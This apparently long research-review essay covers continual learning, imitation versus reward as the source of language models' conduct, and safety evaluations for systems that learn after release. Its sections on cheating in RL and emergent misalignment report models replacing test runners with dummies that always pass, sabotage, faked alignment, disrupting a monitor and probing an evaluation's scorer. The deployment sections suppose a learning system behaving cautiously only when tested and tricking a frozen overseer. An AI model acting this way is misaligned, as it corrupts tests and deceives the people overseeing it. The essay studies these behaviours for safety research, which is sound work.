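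Later projects have made the method more flexible and applied it to larger models. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the whole adapter jointly, whereas Doc-to-LoRA handles each layer independently. *Internalizer* (2026) applies the method to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. With an adapter made from a document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens, about 22 percentage points more than without it. This is a test of recall, and the researchers had not yet measured whether the adapters help with real tasks.

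*vSFT* (2026) comes closer to learning on the job. It uses generated adapters to update an agent's weights repeatedly in response to a supervisor's spoken or written criticism, much as an accountant's corrections would change the bookkeeping assistant. If this works over months of varied tasks, language models will be much harder to distinguish from human-like learners.

### New problems and practice in bulk

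People also learn from far fewer examples than language models do. Patel estimates the difference during training at about a million to one. Optimists reply that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. They argue that what matters is therefore how fast a model learns within a session, and that this has been improving.

Patel begins by observing that models have improved much more slowly at using websites than at coding, even though software can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item, just as it can check a program or a proof. He gives several reasons, including a shortage of good visual training data and one he thinks people underrate, that models can't practise the task in bulk. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same coding problem in identical environments, but Amazon would soon block a thousand bots trying the same checkout.

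Patel expects developers to solve computer use by training AIs on imitation websites, but he doesn't see how they could simulate winning a lawsuit, an election or a market. The result may take years, and nobody can replay the attempt a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. Patel considers it an open question whether skills from tasks that an AI can rehearse would carry over to such work. If they don't, the AI would have to learn it from very little experience, as people do.

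Results since his essay show how quickly models can improve at unfamiliar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The best AI system scored about 0.5% in March, and by late July Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*).

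In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. The foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. The 62.7% is the fair figure for comparing developers, but the gap shows that changing how the model handled its context raised its score by 37 percentage points on the same day.

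If the weights stayed frozen during play, these scores are strong evidence that frozen models can work out new rules by trial and error. They also support the view that a model can do a lot with well-managed context. They are weaker evidence against Byrnes's prediction, which concerns large bodies of interdependent new concepts, because a player can solve a short puzzle without building anything like linear algebra. Developers can also train models on many puzzles of this kind, so the gains fit Patel's account. But if that training taught models a general way to learn new games, that would lend some support to the reply that RL can teach a model to learn within its context.

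Mathematics could provide a harder test. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have had almost no time to examine the manuscripts.

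A correct proof may rely entirely on concepts from the training data. When Byrnes made his argument in March, he thought mathematicians broadly agreed that language models hadn't produced useful new conceptual frameworks. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its definitions, but it can't determine whether a new definition is useful. To challenge Byrnes, mathematicians would need to find manuscripts in which the model introduced a fruitful concept and then built further concepts on it, with no training in between. If the manuscripts instead contain hundreds of correct results in existing frameworks, they will show that language models can do a great deal of original mathematics without the kind of learning he says they lack.

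## Whether behaviour comes from imitation or from reward

A language model that could do everything an AGI has to do might still be dangerous, so researchers also want to know why current models mostly behave well. For example, a bookkeeping assistant that reports a mistake it could easily have hidden may do so because the bookkeepers in its training text usually admit mistakes, or because admitting mistakes earned a high score during RL.

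The two explanations predict different behaviour in a month when nobody checks the books. An assistant that imitates honest people well should stay honest, because most of them would. An assistant that learned honesty from reward may have learned to be honest only where someone could find out.

If today's models behave well because they imitate human text, their behaviour is decent evidence about an AGI that also gets most of its behaviour from human text, but very weak evidence about one that learns by trial and error.

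### How text becomes behaviour

Byrnes thinks language models behave decently mainly because they reproduce human text. In *Foom & Doom 2* he calls pretraining a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior", because a network that learns to predict what people write also learns to write it, without needing any desire to. People, by contrast, copy what they see others do only if they want to, as when they see Ahmed queue for ice cream and decide whether to join him.

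Language models learn human habits from the text they imitate. In ordinary documents, people who write something kind are rarely plotting, so users can reasonably assume the same of a language model that writes something kind. For this reason, Byrnes agreed in 2025 with most alignment researchers that the models of the time generally weren't scheming. He cautioned that training text includes a lot of fiction, and that a network may generalize from its training in ways no human would, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats.

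Byrnes expects RL for success to erode this decency, because RL on tasks with checkable answers rewards whatever passes the check, including lies that the check misses. He thinks this training increases competence but also raises the ratio of treacherous to sincere good behaviour. Better checks would limit that rise, but he doesn't know whether they could prevent it entirely, because gaining power would help with almost any task.

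Byrnes had little evidence for his view in 2025. Heavy users had reported that the new reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones, and he accepted that faulty training tasks explained some of this.

When developers optimise a language model too hard against a reward model built from human judgements, it starts to print nonsense such as "bean bean bean". A defender of language models can point out that this output is useless rather than dangerous. Byrnes replies that this kind of RL makes language models less capable, whereas RL would be the source of all of a brain-like AGI's competence, so one with a bad reward function would pursue strange goals intelligently. RL on checkable answers lies between these cases, because it makes language models more capable but can also reward cheating.

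Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, replied to Byrnes that the two kinds of system may not stay so separate. If developers return to agents like MuZero, he expects them to use language models as components, and he thinks methods such as interpretability and RL from human feedback would carry over. Some good conduct learned from text might too. But a component that supplies a planner with knowledge doesn't necessarily determine the planner's goals.

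### How many bits each stage supplies

Byrnes illustrates the importance of pretraining with invented numbers for a difficult mathematical proof. A network with random weights would write a correct proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Each stage of training raises that probability, and the size of its contribution can be expressed in bits:

bits = log₂(probability after the stage / probability before it)

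One bit doubles the probability.

| Stage | Probability of a correct proof afterwards | Bits supplied | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 | 95% |
| RL from human feedback | 1% | 3.3 | 2% |
| RL on checkable answers | 30% | 4.9 | 3% |

Byrnes puts pretraining's share at 99%, a little more than his example gives, but the difference hardly matters for a guess like this. He also points out that the later stages change the weights much less. RL from human feedback uses far less computation than pretraining, and he thinks RL on checkable answers uses most of its computation to generate attempts and makes relatively few updates.

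The calculation fairly describes where skill comes from, but most of the 156 bits have nothing to do with conduct. A random network produces gibberish, so the calculation counts what pretraining adds in spelling and notation before it counts any gain in mathematics.

We also can't tell from bits of skill which of two equally skilled behaviours a model will choose. Suppose that after pretraining the bookkeeping assistant is equally likely to report a mistake and to hide it well. Training that raises the probability of hiding it from 50% to 99.9% supplies only one bit. Turning an assistant that is honest 99.9% of the time into one that is dishonest 99.9% of the time takes about ten bits. RL could therefore supply a twentieth of the bits behind a model's skill and still determine whether it is honest.

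The shares also depend on the task. If a pretrained model had a 10⁻²⁰ chance of producing a harder proof and RL raised that chance to 30%, RL would supply about 65 of the 164 bits, or 39%. Successes would be too rare at first for RL to rely on them alone, so developers would have to reward partial progress or start with easier problems.

Experiments have given conflicting results on how much later training adds. *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from Anthropic (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), cites results on both sides. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text, which suggests that later training mostly draws out abilities the model already has. But when Donoway and colleagues (2025) trained small pretrained models on hard chess puzzles, the models seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

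### Does training on reward create a wish for reward?

Some warnings about RL assume that a system trained on reward will come to want reward itself. Turner disputed this in 2022, arguing that reward is not the optimisation target. Shard theory makes the same claim about people. If the firm's assistant is rewarded while working on the accounts, training strengthens its habits of finding and closing accounts, whether or not it ever thinks about reward.

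Turner defines a reward optimiser by what it chooses. The firm could let its assistant choose between full points for a month it hasn't closed and a properly closed month with no points. A reward optimiser would reliably take the points, while an assistant that cared about the accounts would close the month. The second assistant would also have a reason to leave the scoring system alone, because giving itself points for doing nothing would train it to stop doing the accounts.

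One reply is that training selects systems that score well, so it should favour systems that try to score well. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies a high score. If the assistant earns points only in months when the accounts really balance, a system that aims for balanced accounts will score as well as one that aims for points. Turner's argument is convincing as long as points and balanced accounts go together. But once the assistant can earn points by moving every discrepancy into a suspense account, a system that aims for points will outscore one that aims for accurate accounts.

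*When is reward ever the optimization target* asks for proofs or experiments showing when RL systems do aim at reward, and notes that the writer gwern thinks a broad range of them do. Turner's argument was about RL methods without a world-model, including those commonly used on language models. gwern objects that these methods can still produce a network that learns to plan, and that its planning may aim at reward. Turner's claim also seems less secure for a human-like learner, which chooses plans by how much reward it expects from them.

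Turner has since concluded that he was wrong to assume an agent would form its main values before it learned about reward, as people do. Language models have already learned about reward from text when RL begins, so RL could strengthen thoughts about it. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce it spontaneously. In support, he cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged a model towards rewriting its own reward function, which it did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

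Loose terms make this dispute harder to follow. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and tampering with the reward as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. Turner distinguishes finding an unintended way to pass a test from wanting the reward for its own sake, and thinks almost all the cheating seen so far is the first kind. The distinction is useful, but researchers can rarely tell which kind they are seeing by watching a model cheat.

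Alex Mallen's behavioural selection model explains why. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says researchers should ask which patterns of thought cause behaviour that leads training to keep those patterns. Several very different patterns meet this condition. An assistant might use the suspense-account trick because it wants a high score, because it is scheming, or because it has picked up a jumble of habits that happened to be rewarded.

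All three assistants would behave the same way in training, but probably differently after release. The one that wants a high score would look for new ways to get it, and might deceive its managers if that worked. The schemer would try to weaken the managers' control. The one with a jumble of habits would repeat familiar tricks, and probably wouldn't carry out a plan unlike anything training had rewarded. The model is much less informative about which of them training will produce, and it leaves out changes that come from a system reflecting on its own aims.

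### Training as the choice of a character

Marks and colleagues' account of training is closer to Byrnes's view of imitation. They propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, called the Assistant. When developers train the network to give a certain answer to a request, the Assistant becomes more like a character who would give that answer.

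This would explain a strange result from Betley and colleagues (2025). They trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and it then expressed wishes to harm people and take over the world. Those wishes have little to do with coding, but someone who secretly plants security holes is more likely than most programmers to be malicious.

The reasoning resembles Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Suppose the network initially gives a 99% probability to the Assistant being honest and 1% to its being malicious. An honest programmer would plant a security hole without being asked 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one example, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to

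(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

Suppose the user had asked for insecure code. Both characters would usually supply it, so the example barely distinguishes them and the probability stays close to 1%. When researchers added such a request to the training examples, the model did not become broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child who learns to act by playing a bully in a school play and one who learns to bully by being praised for real bullying.

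Wang and colleagues (2025) also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly controlled this kind of wider misconduct. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters, so the training seems to have drawn on a type of character the model had already learned.

But a chosen character doesn't explain all of a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether the model will solve an easy probability problem (heads) or write a program to poison a city's water (tails). The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before its later training, the same network typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability across many such messages. Later training therefore changed what the network predicted even when the Assistant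 wasn't speaking.

Marks and colleagues also describe how reward could produce an aim that no character has. If developers rewarded a model for holding users' attention, it might learn to switch characters until one held the user's attention, even though none of the characters cared about attention. They expect that much more RL would create more opportunities for such aims to arise. They had the impression that the character model did not become less accurate in 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but they didn't measure this.

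### When cheating spreads to other misconduct

Betley and colleagues used supervised examples of bad code. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether RL could have a similar effect. They told a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through extra training on invented documents, and then trained it by RL on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks, where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious people, attempt sabotage, and fake agreement with its developers' aims.

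Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, list three remedies that worked in Anthropic's study: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The third is the most informative here because the model still learned to cheat and earned reward for it, but the cheating no longer led to the other misconduct.

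An account based only on which actions earn reward does not easily explain this result, since the actions and rewards were much the same and only the description had changed. The character model predicts it. But the trained model may instead have learned to misbehave only when its instructions permit cheating, and the later tests gave no such permission. Researchers could check whether ordinary cheating continues without permission. If it did while the other misconduct stayed absent, the character model would have much better support.

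*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026) repeats the study with open models, because outsiders can't examine Anthropic's model or its training tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom, working at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on programming-contest problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the instructions described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them under most training settings. In another, the models trained on about 70,000 invented documents about the loopholes, and the instructions didn't mention them. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

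The cheating spread only unevenly to other misconduct. Golechha and colleagues combined six tests into an average misconduct rate, which was 4.0% to 6.4% in the worst runs with written hints and 5.7% to 12.8% in the runs that learned to cheat after training on documents.

A single test accounted for almost 11 of the 12.8 percentage points in the highest figure. In that test, the smaller Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials. In a second run that differed only in its random starting conditions, it did so in 39%. A comparison model given the same training with the loopholes closed also became slightly more prone to misconduct, so the cheating may not have caused all of the increase.

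Some of the change came before RL, when training on the documents alone raised the misconduct score of the larger model in each family. This increase favours imitation, because the models had only been trained on documents about cheating and had not yet earned any reward for using the loopholes. Anthropic's study had found no such increase.

Golechha and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model made the larger Olmo model more likely to cheat without mentioning it in its written reasoning. They suspect that this kind of cheating spreads less because the model has only memorised a trick.

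Yudelson and Ivanov removed the documents and the hints. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b by RL on varied coding tasks and left the models to find the loopholes. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. In some tasks it couldn't edit the tests, so it replaced the program that ran them with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more in settings they hadn't trained on, including a chess match against a strong program.

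Both models' wider conduct barely changed, and they scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests. The only exception was that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, which it had also done before the training. Supervised training on bad examples did make both models broadly malicious, so they weren't immune to such changes.

Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks, not a general drive for reward or a malicious character. In one test, the models could have searched the computer for the file that calculated their reward. They exploited the file the few times they found it, but they often didn't look very hard. This is what we would expect on Turner's account, since a system that wanted reward for its own sake should have searched harder. The result also counts against the idea that RL for success quickly makes a language model callous, at least in training runs of this size.

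The result has other explanations. Almost all the tasks involved software, and a longer or better-tuned training run might have produced a stronger drive. A slight penalty for long answers may also have discouraged searching. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the documents in the earlier studies could have taught models to represent reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character. If so, some of the spread in Anthropic's study came from documents in the model's training data, and RL brought it out.

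Yudelson and Ivanov also tried the opposite of Anthropic's reframing. Partway through training, they began telling the models that cheating was evil and that they must never do it. Reward fell for a while as the models obeyed, then rose as they went back to cheating, and their wider conduct didn't change. The character model might seem to predict that it would get worse, because someone who cheats after such a warning looks worse than someone who cheats without one. But the models never mentioned the warning in the reasoning Yudelson and Ivanov read. By then the models may have been cheating out of habit, in which case the warning would have had little effect on how they saw their own conduct.

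### Results that would separate the explanations

Cheating is now common enough to distort measurements of ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated. This wide range shows that the model cheated on many long tasks, but it doesn't show why. People who write about programming describe many shortcuts that the model could have copied, and RL could also have rewarded it for finding its own.

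In August METR reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their evaluation's scorer worked. This behaviour seems more likely to come from reward than from imitation, since few people in ordinary text go to such lengths to understand a scoring system. But agents might investigate a scorer because they want a high score, because a high score would help them achieve something else, or because RL had repeatedly rewarded them for investigating scorers.

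A more decisive experiment would vary the text and the reward separately. Researchers could give copies of one pretrained model different documents, some presenting cheating as villainous, some presenting it as harmless cleverness, and some not mentioning it. They could then train every copy with RL on the same tasks with the same loopholes, and test its behaviour outside those tasks after small, medium and very large amounts of training.

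If imitation is mostly responsible, the copies that read about villains should behave worst, even when all the copies cheat equally often. If reward is mostly responsible, misconduct should increase with the amount of RL, whatever the copies have read. The result could also be mixed, with the documents mattering at first and then less as RL continues. That would fit Byrnes's prediction best and give developers some idea of how much RL they could use before good conduct in earlier models stopped being informative.

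Tice and colleagues (2026) showed that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. They got this effect without changing the reward, but their result doesn't show how long it would last under much heavier RL.

Turner's test, in which a model chooses between points and a finished task, could show whether the model is motivated by reward. He would count it as a reward optimiser if, without instructions or examples teaching it to do so, it chose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. A language model might do this because it was trained on text about clever machines chasing reward, so one of his further tests is to repeat the result with a model whose pretraining text contained nothing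 about AI. If that model also chose reward, imitation of such text couldn't be the explanation.

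## What changes when a system keeps learning after release

The experiments that could distinguish imitation from reward would each test a model with particular weights, so their results would apply to a released model only while its weights stayed the same. Freezing the weights means that customers get the model testers examined. If something goes wrong a year later, investigators can send the same request to the same network.

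A model with frozen weights can still behave badly. Customers may use it in situations that nobody tested, and an assistant that keeps notes may behave differently as the notes pile up. The assistant's owner can read the notes and delete a bad one, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad lesson from the weights, because the network stores it in the same numbers as everything else it has learned.

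### How a safety test goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known security flaws, and writes secure code by default. After release, CodeBot keeps learning from its users, and its weights change whenever they accept, reject or correct a suggestion.

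Over the next six months, CodeBot gains abilities that the testers didn't find. Security researchers discuss flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Nobody intended this, but the testers' report no longer describes what CodeBot can do.

CodeBot's refusals also weaken. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are professionals testing their own defences, and many of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from whatever satisfies users, it learns to give way when they object. User satisfaction may be an even worse signal than the essay suggests, because a criminal who gets working malware is satisfied too. If CodeBot gives in to 100 people who object, and five of them are lying, it may still count 100 successes.

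Finally, CodeBot may learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and behave more cautiously in response. This is the most speculative of the changes, because ordinary users would give CodeBot no reason to treat testers differently. It is more plausible if the tests also change CodeBot's weights. According to the essay, constant testing would become part of the training, and CodeBot might learn to pass tests instead of learning to be safe. Developers could avoid this by testing a copy of the current weights with learning switched off, though they would have to keep making new copies.

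The essay concludes that an evaluation of such a system has a "half-life" but doesn't estimate its length. It also acknowledges that, as of January 2026, leading models weren't yet learning from users at scale.

### Measuring what further training does to safety

Qi and colleagues (2024) measured a similar effect by giving finished models more training. They found that as few as ten harmful examples can compromise a model's safety training, and that harmless data can weaken it too.

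In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. They then sent each model 520 harmful requests and used another model to judge whether the answers were unsafe. Before this training, Qwen2.5 had given unsafe answers to 2.1% of the requests and LLaMA-3.1 to 3.2%. The table shows the average rates across the four stages of training.

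| Model | Ordinary training | Randomly chosen examples | Examples chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1 (8 billion) | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

The last column shows their remedy. The length of an example's gradient measures how strongly that example changes the weights during gradient descent. Bach and colleagues found that examples with long gradients did the most damage, so they trained only on the 20% of each batch whose gradients were closest to the median length.

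The damaging examples covered harmless topics. In the general instructions, most were tasks with very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens. The models usually gave long answers, so learning to give very short ones required a big change. Bach and colleagues think such changes push a model back towards its behaviour after pretraining, before any safety training. As evidence, they found that models trained on these examples ended up closer to their pretrained versions than models trained on examples with medium gradients.

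Selecting examples at random also helped, so part of the benefit may come from training on less data. Random selection produced about a fifth of the improvement in Qwen2.5 and nearly half in the other two models. The full remedy took 51% more computation than ordinary training, and the models learned their tasks about as well as with ordinary training. But Qwen2.5 still gave unsafe answers almost five times as often as it had at the start. Bach and colleagues also intended some loss of refusals, since they put the general instructions first to make the models less likely to refuse harmless requests.

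A model's refusals today don't show how close it is to losing them. Peng and colleagues (2024) found that refusals survive small random changes to the weights and then collapse abruptly when the changes get larger. They devised a score called VISAGE to measure how much room a model has. Researchers change the weights by various amounts in many random directions and record S, the percentage of harmful requests that then succeed:

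VISAGE = average of (100 − S)

Bach and colleagues define drift as the fall in this score since release:

drift(t) = VISAGE(θ₀) − VISAGE(θₜ)

where θ₀ stands for the weights at release and θₜ for the weights after stage t. Qwen2.5 began at 78.5. After one round of training on 3,000 randomly chosen instructions it scored 57.0, a drift of 21.5 points. With the longest gradients the drift was 29.7 points, and with medium ones it was 13.0. The score covers only refusals of harmful requests, so it could stay level while a model became less honest or acquired a new aim.

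These experiments used staged fine-tuning, in which researchers choose the data, train the model for a while and stop. The model's behaviour therefore couldn't affect what it learned next, whereas CodeBot's would, because giving way to users would encourage more of them to object. Four stages also can't show whether the damage would level off or keep growing over years of use, and training that included regular corrections might do less harm. The results do show that safety behaviour can fade when nobody is attacking it, which makes the account of CodeBot's weakening refusals much more believable.

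### New concepts and the sharp left turn

The models in these experiments lost something they had learned. Byrnes worries more about a system that forgets nothing but keeps inventing things.

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data, because they generate ideas, select the ones that make sense, and build further ideas on those. Byrnes thinks an AI that could do all of this would go far beyond its training, both in mathematics and in fields where no software can check its work.

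Such a system would also create new choices for itself. Byrnes calls this a "self-generated distribution shift", because the system's own discoveries take it into situations its training didn't cover. He connects Soares's "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities generalise further than its good behaviour, to the point at which AI becomes capable of this open-ended learning.

Suppose a bookkeeping assistant has learned to report all the firm's debts honestly. After two years it invents a contract that is part loan and part insurance, which no accounting rule covers. The assistant may have learned to report whatever the rules call a debt, or to tell lenders about any money the firm may have to pay back. Both aims have led to the same reports until now, but only the second leads it to disclose the new contract.

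The assistant would pass every test it passed before release, because it still reports every ordinary debt. Repeating those tests can detect whether a system has forgotten its training, but it can't show how the system will extend its aims to things that didn't exist when people wrote the tests.

Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect abilities to extend more reliably than aims. If the assistant misjudges how the contract will work, the firm loses money and the assistant learns from the mistake. But its predictions may all come true even if it extends honesty in the wrong way, and then nothing corrects it. People can object, but only after they notice the contract and understand it.

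Human history suggests that aims may persist but change in how they are applied. When people invented software, they had to decide whether copying a program was theft. They still cared about theft but disagreed about what it covered, and nobody could have settled the question by looking up what earlier generations had meant by the word. An AI could likewise keep a recognisable form of honesty but apply it in ways its developers would reject.

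Byrnes also compares a learning AGI to a new president who sincerely wants to avoid corruption. She can give an honest accountant her bank passwords and meet a sensible friend regularly, but she can't reliably decide today what she will want in six months.

The danger of continued learning depends largely on how closely people supervise it. Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev who sets up the first humans and then leaves for 100,000 years. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* concludes from this that the danger lies in learning without frequent and meaningful feedback. An AI that thought much faster than its developers could form many new concepts between two of their reviews, even though they wouldn't be away for 100,000 years.

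Pope is more hopeful. In a passage discussed in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he points out that researchers can already experiment on AI systems that learn during use and improve their methods step by step. This works well for forgetting, as Bach and colleagues' results show, but less well for the problem of the new contract, at least until researchers have a system that keeps building on its own inventions. In January 2025, Byrnes thought no public model did this to any significant degree, though he allowed that one might within a year.

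### The case against freezing

A system that never changes can also become unsafe, because the world around it changes. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes several ways this happens, all of which could affect a frozen bookkeeping assistant. Its own habits could change how others behave, for example if suppliers find out which invoices it pays without question. The bank could change its procedures, or the owner could start to care more about cash than growth. Somebody could also send a kind of forgery that didn't exist during training.

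Behdin and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A controller that stopped learning after training failed as friction built up, while one that kept learning continued to work.

Some commercial systems already learn while in use. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers update it every 1.5 to 2 hours based on which suggestions people accept. This method led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. Lyft has matched drivers with passengers in a similar way since 2021, and the company credits the system with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year.

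Cursor Tab is the nearest real system to CodeBot here, and it learns from much the same signal, which is whether programmers accept its suggestions. Acceptance shows that a programmer liked a suggestion, but not that the code was secure. The reported gains are in usefulness, so we can't tell from them whether safety behaviour held up. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to systems that keep receiving a reward signal their developers can trust. Lyft can get such a signal by counting completed rides, but nobody has an equally good measure of honesty.

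One reply to the objection that fixed systems are safer is that a fixed system either gets worse or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. A learning system could also adapt to new safety rules without being retrained from scratch.

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows both a benefit and a danger of adaptation in a toy experiment. It simulates a bacterium steered by a very small controller, where controllers that stayed near food lasted longer and left more copies. When the left and right food sensors were swapped, a frozen controller steered away from the food, while a population that kept adapting recovered. But in a simpler version, the same process produced an unintended solution, a constant backward push that kept the bacterium near food without using the sensors.

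Developers can retrain a system regularly and test each version before release, instead of freezing it forever or letting it learn without limits. Behdin and colleagues accept that regular retraining is a form of adaptation, but object that it depends on people to decide when and how the system changes. For an AGI, that dependence looks more like an advantage, because it gives people a chance to refuse an update. The practical question is how much a system may learn before someone tests it again.

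### Keeping track of a system that changes

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting drift by requiring a system to stay within some measurable distance of the version that testers approved, and retesting it if it goes further. VISAGE could supply such a distance for refusals, but each measurement requires testing many altered copies of the model, which takes a lot of compute. If each new approval resets the point from which drift is measured, a limit of 5 points would allow a total drift of up to 50 points over ten rounds.

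The essay also proposes keeping detailed logs of what a system has learned from its users. After an accident, investigators could use them to determine whether the original training or later learning caused it. If developers also saved earlier weights, they could restore a version from before the trouble began. Behdin and colleagues similarly recommend keeping a fallback ready. But a log of 400 million requests a day would be hard to search, and even a complete one would record the system's experiences but not what it had concluded from them.

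A third proposal is to build systems with a stable part that governs safety and a changing part that learns. Current networks are not divided this way, since the same weights hold both safety training and everything else. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning, reports that putting new knowledge in separate modules protects the old knowledge but can make it harder for each to benefit from the other. This could be a serious weakness for safety, because a stable part that recognised dishonesty in ordinary accounts would also have to recognise it in a contract that the changing part had just invented.

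Developers could also keep a frozen copy of the system and let it veto the later version's actions. Byrnes thinks this is reasonable, but he warns that the later version might trick the copy. The later version might also have changed for the better, in which case the copy would hold it back.

Regulators would have to change their methods too. If a system keeps learning, a document describing its abilities soon goes out of date, and nobody can say exactly when one version ends and the next begins. The essay therefore recommends continuous certification, in which regulators can see how a system is behaving at any time. At Cursor Tab's pace, the results of a week-long test would be at least 84 updates out of date. Regulators would need either much faster tests or the power to slow the updates.

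Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, add that malicious users could feed a learning system harmful data. They suggest monitoring after release as a partial remedy, and note that the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act already requires some. Monitoring can catch damage once it shows in a system's behaviour, but by then the system may have been learning the wrong thing for weeks.

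Interpretability might show that a model's refusal mechanism is weakening while the model still passes its tests. The Oxford essay compares today's evaluations to a driving test for a car that rebuilds its own engine afterwards, and suggests checking whether the brakes are still connected. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produced a model's refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates instead of trying thousands of prompts. This would be especially useful because Peng and colleagues found that refusals collapse abruptly, so behaviour alone might give very little warning. However, the essay acknowledges that current methods describe a network at one moment and that nobody has mature tools for following its mechanisms as they change.

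Byrnes's warning against relying on interpretability alone also applies here. Some of what a human-like learner knows may be too hard to describe, and its world-model may hold millions of entries, which keep changing. In *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, he adds that researchers would therefore have to keep pausing the system to re-inspect it, and that a firm that did this would lose to a less careful competitor that ran its AGI at full speed.

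Checking 50 known features would be much easier than studying millions of entries, and automated tools might make the pauses short. But a refusal mechanism could stay intact through every update and still fail to respond to a new kind of harm, because it depends on concepts that the system had when researchers found the mechanism. Researchers would then have to study the new concepts too, which brings back the problem of scale. The objection about competition depends instead on what other firms may do. If regulators required every developer to pause for the same checks, a careful firm would lose much less by pausing, although developers beyond the regulators' reach could still get ahead without pausing.

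## How to divide safety research between the two models

Keeping up with a system that never stops learning would take many researchers, but most safety researchers now work on language models. How many of them should switch to studying such systems depends on how likely developers are to build AGI some other way than with language models, and on how much of the current work would still be useful if they did.

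### The odds of a new paradigm

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander responds to people who think AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far away to worry about. He estimates the wait for a new paradigm using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Language models and the transformer were nine years old, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine years. Modern deep learning was 16 years old, so he expects an advance of that size in about 16.

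The rule assumes that we are seeing the paradigm at a random point in its life. If it has lasted T years and will last L years in total, the fraction T/L is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A successor arrives within t years if L is at most T + t, which means that T/L is at least T/(T + t). So

P(successor within t years) = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

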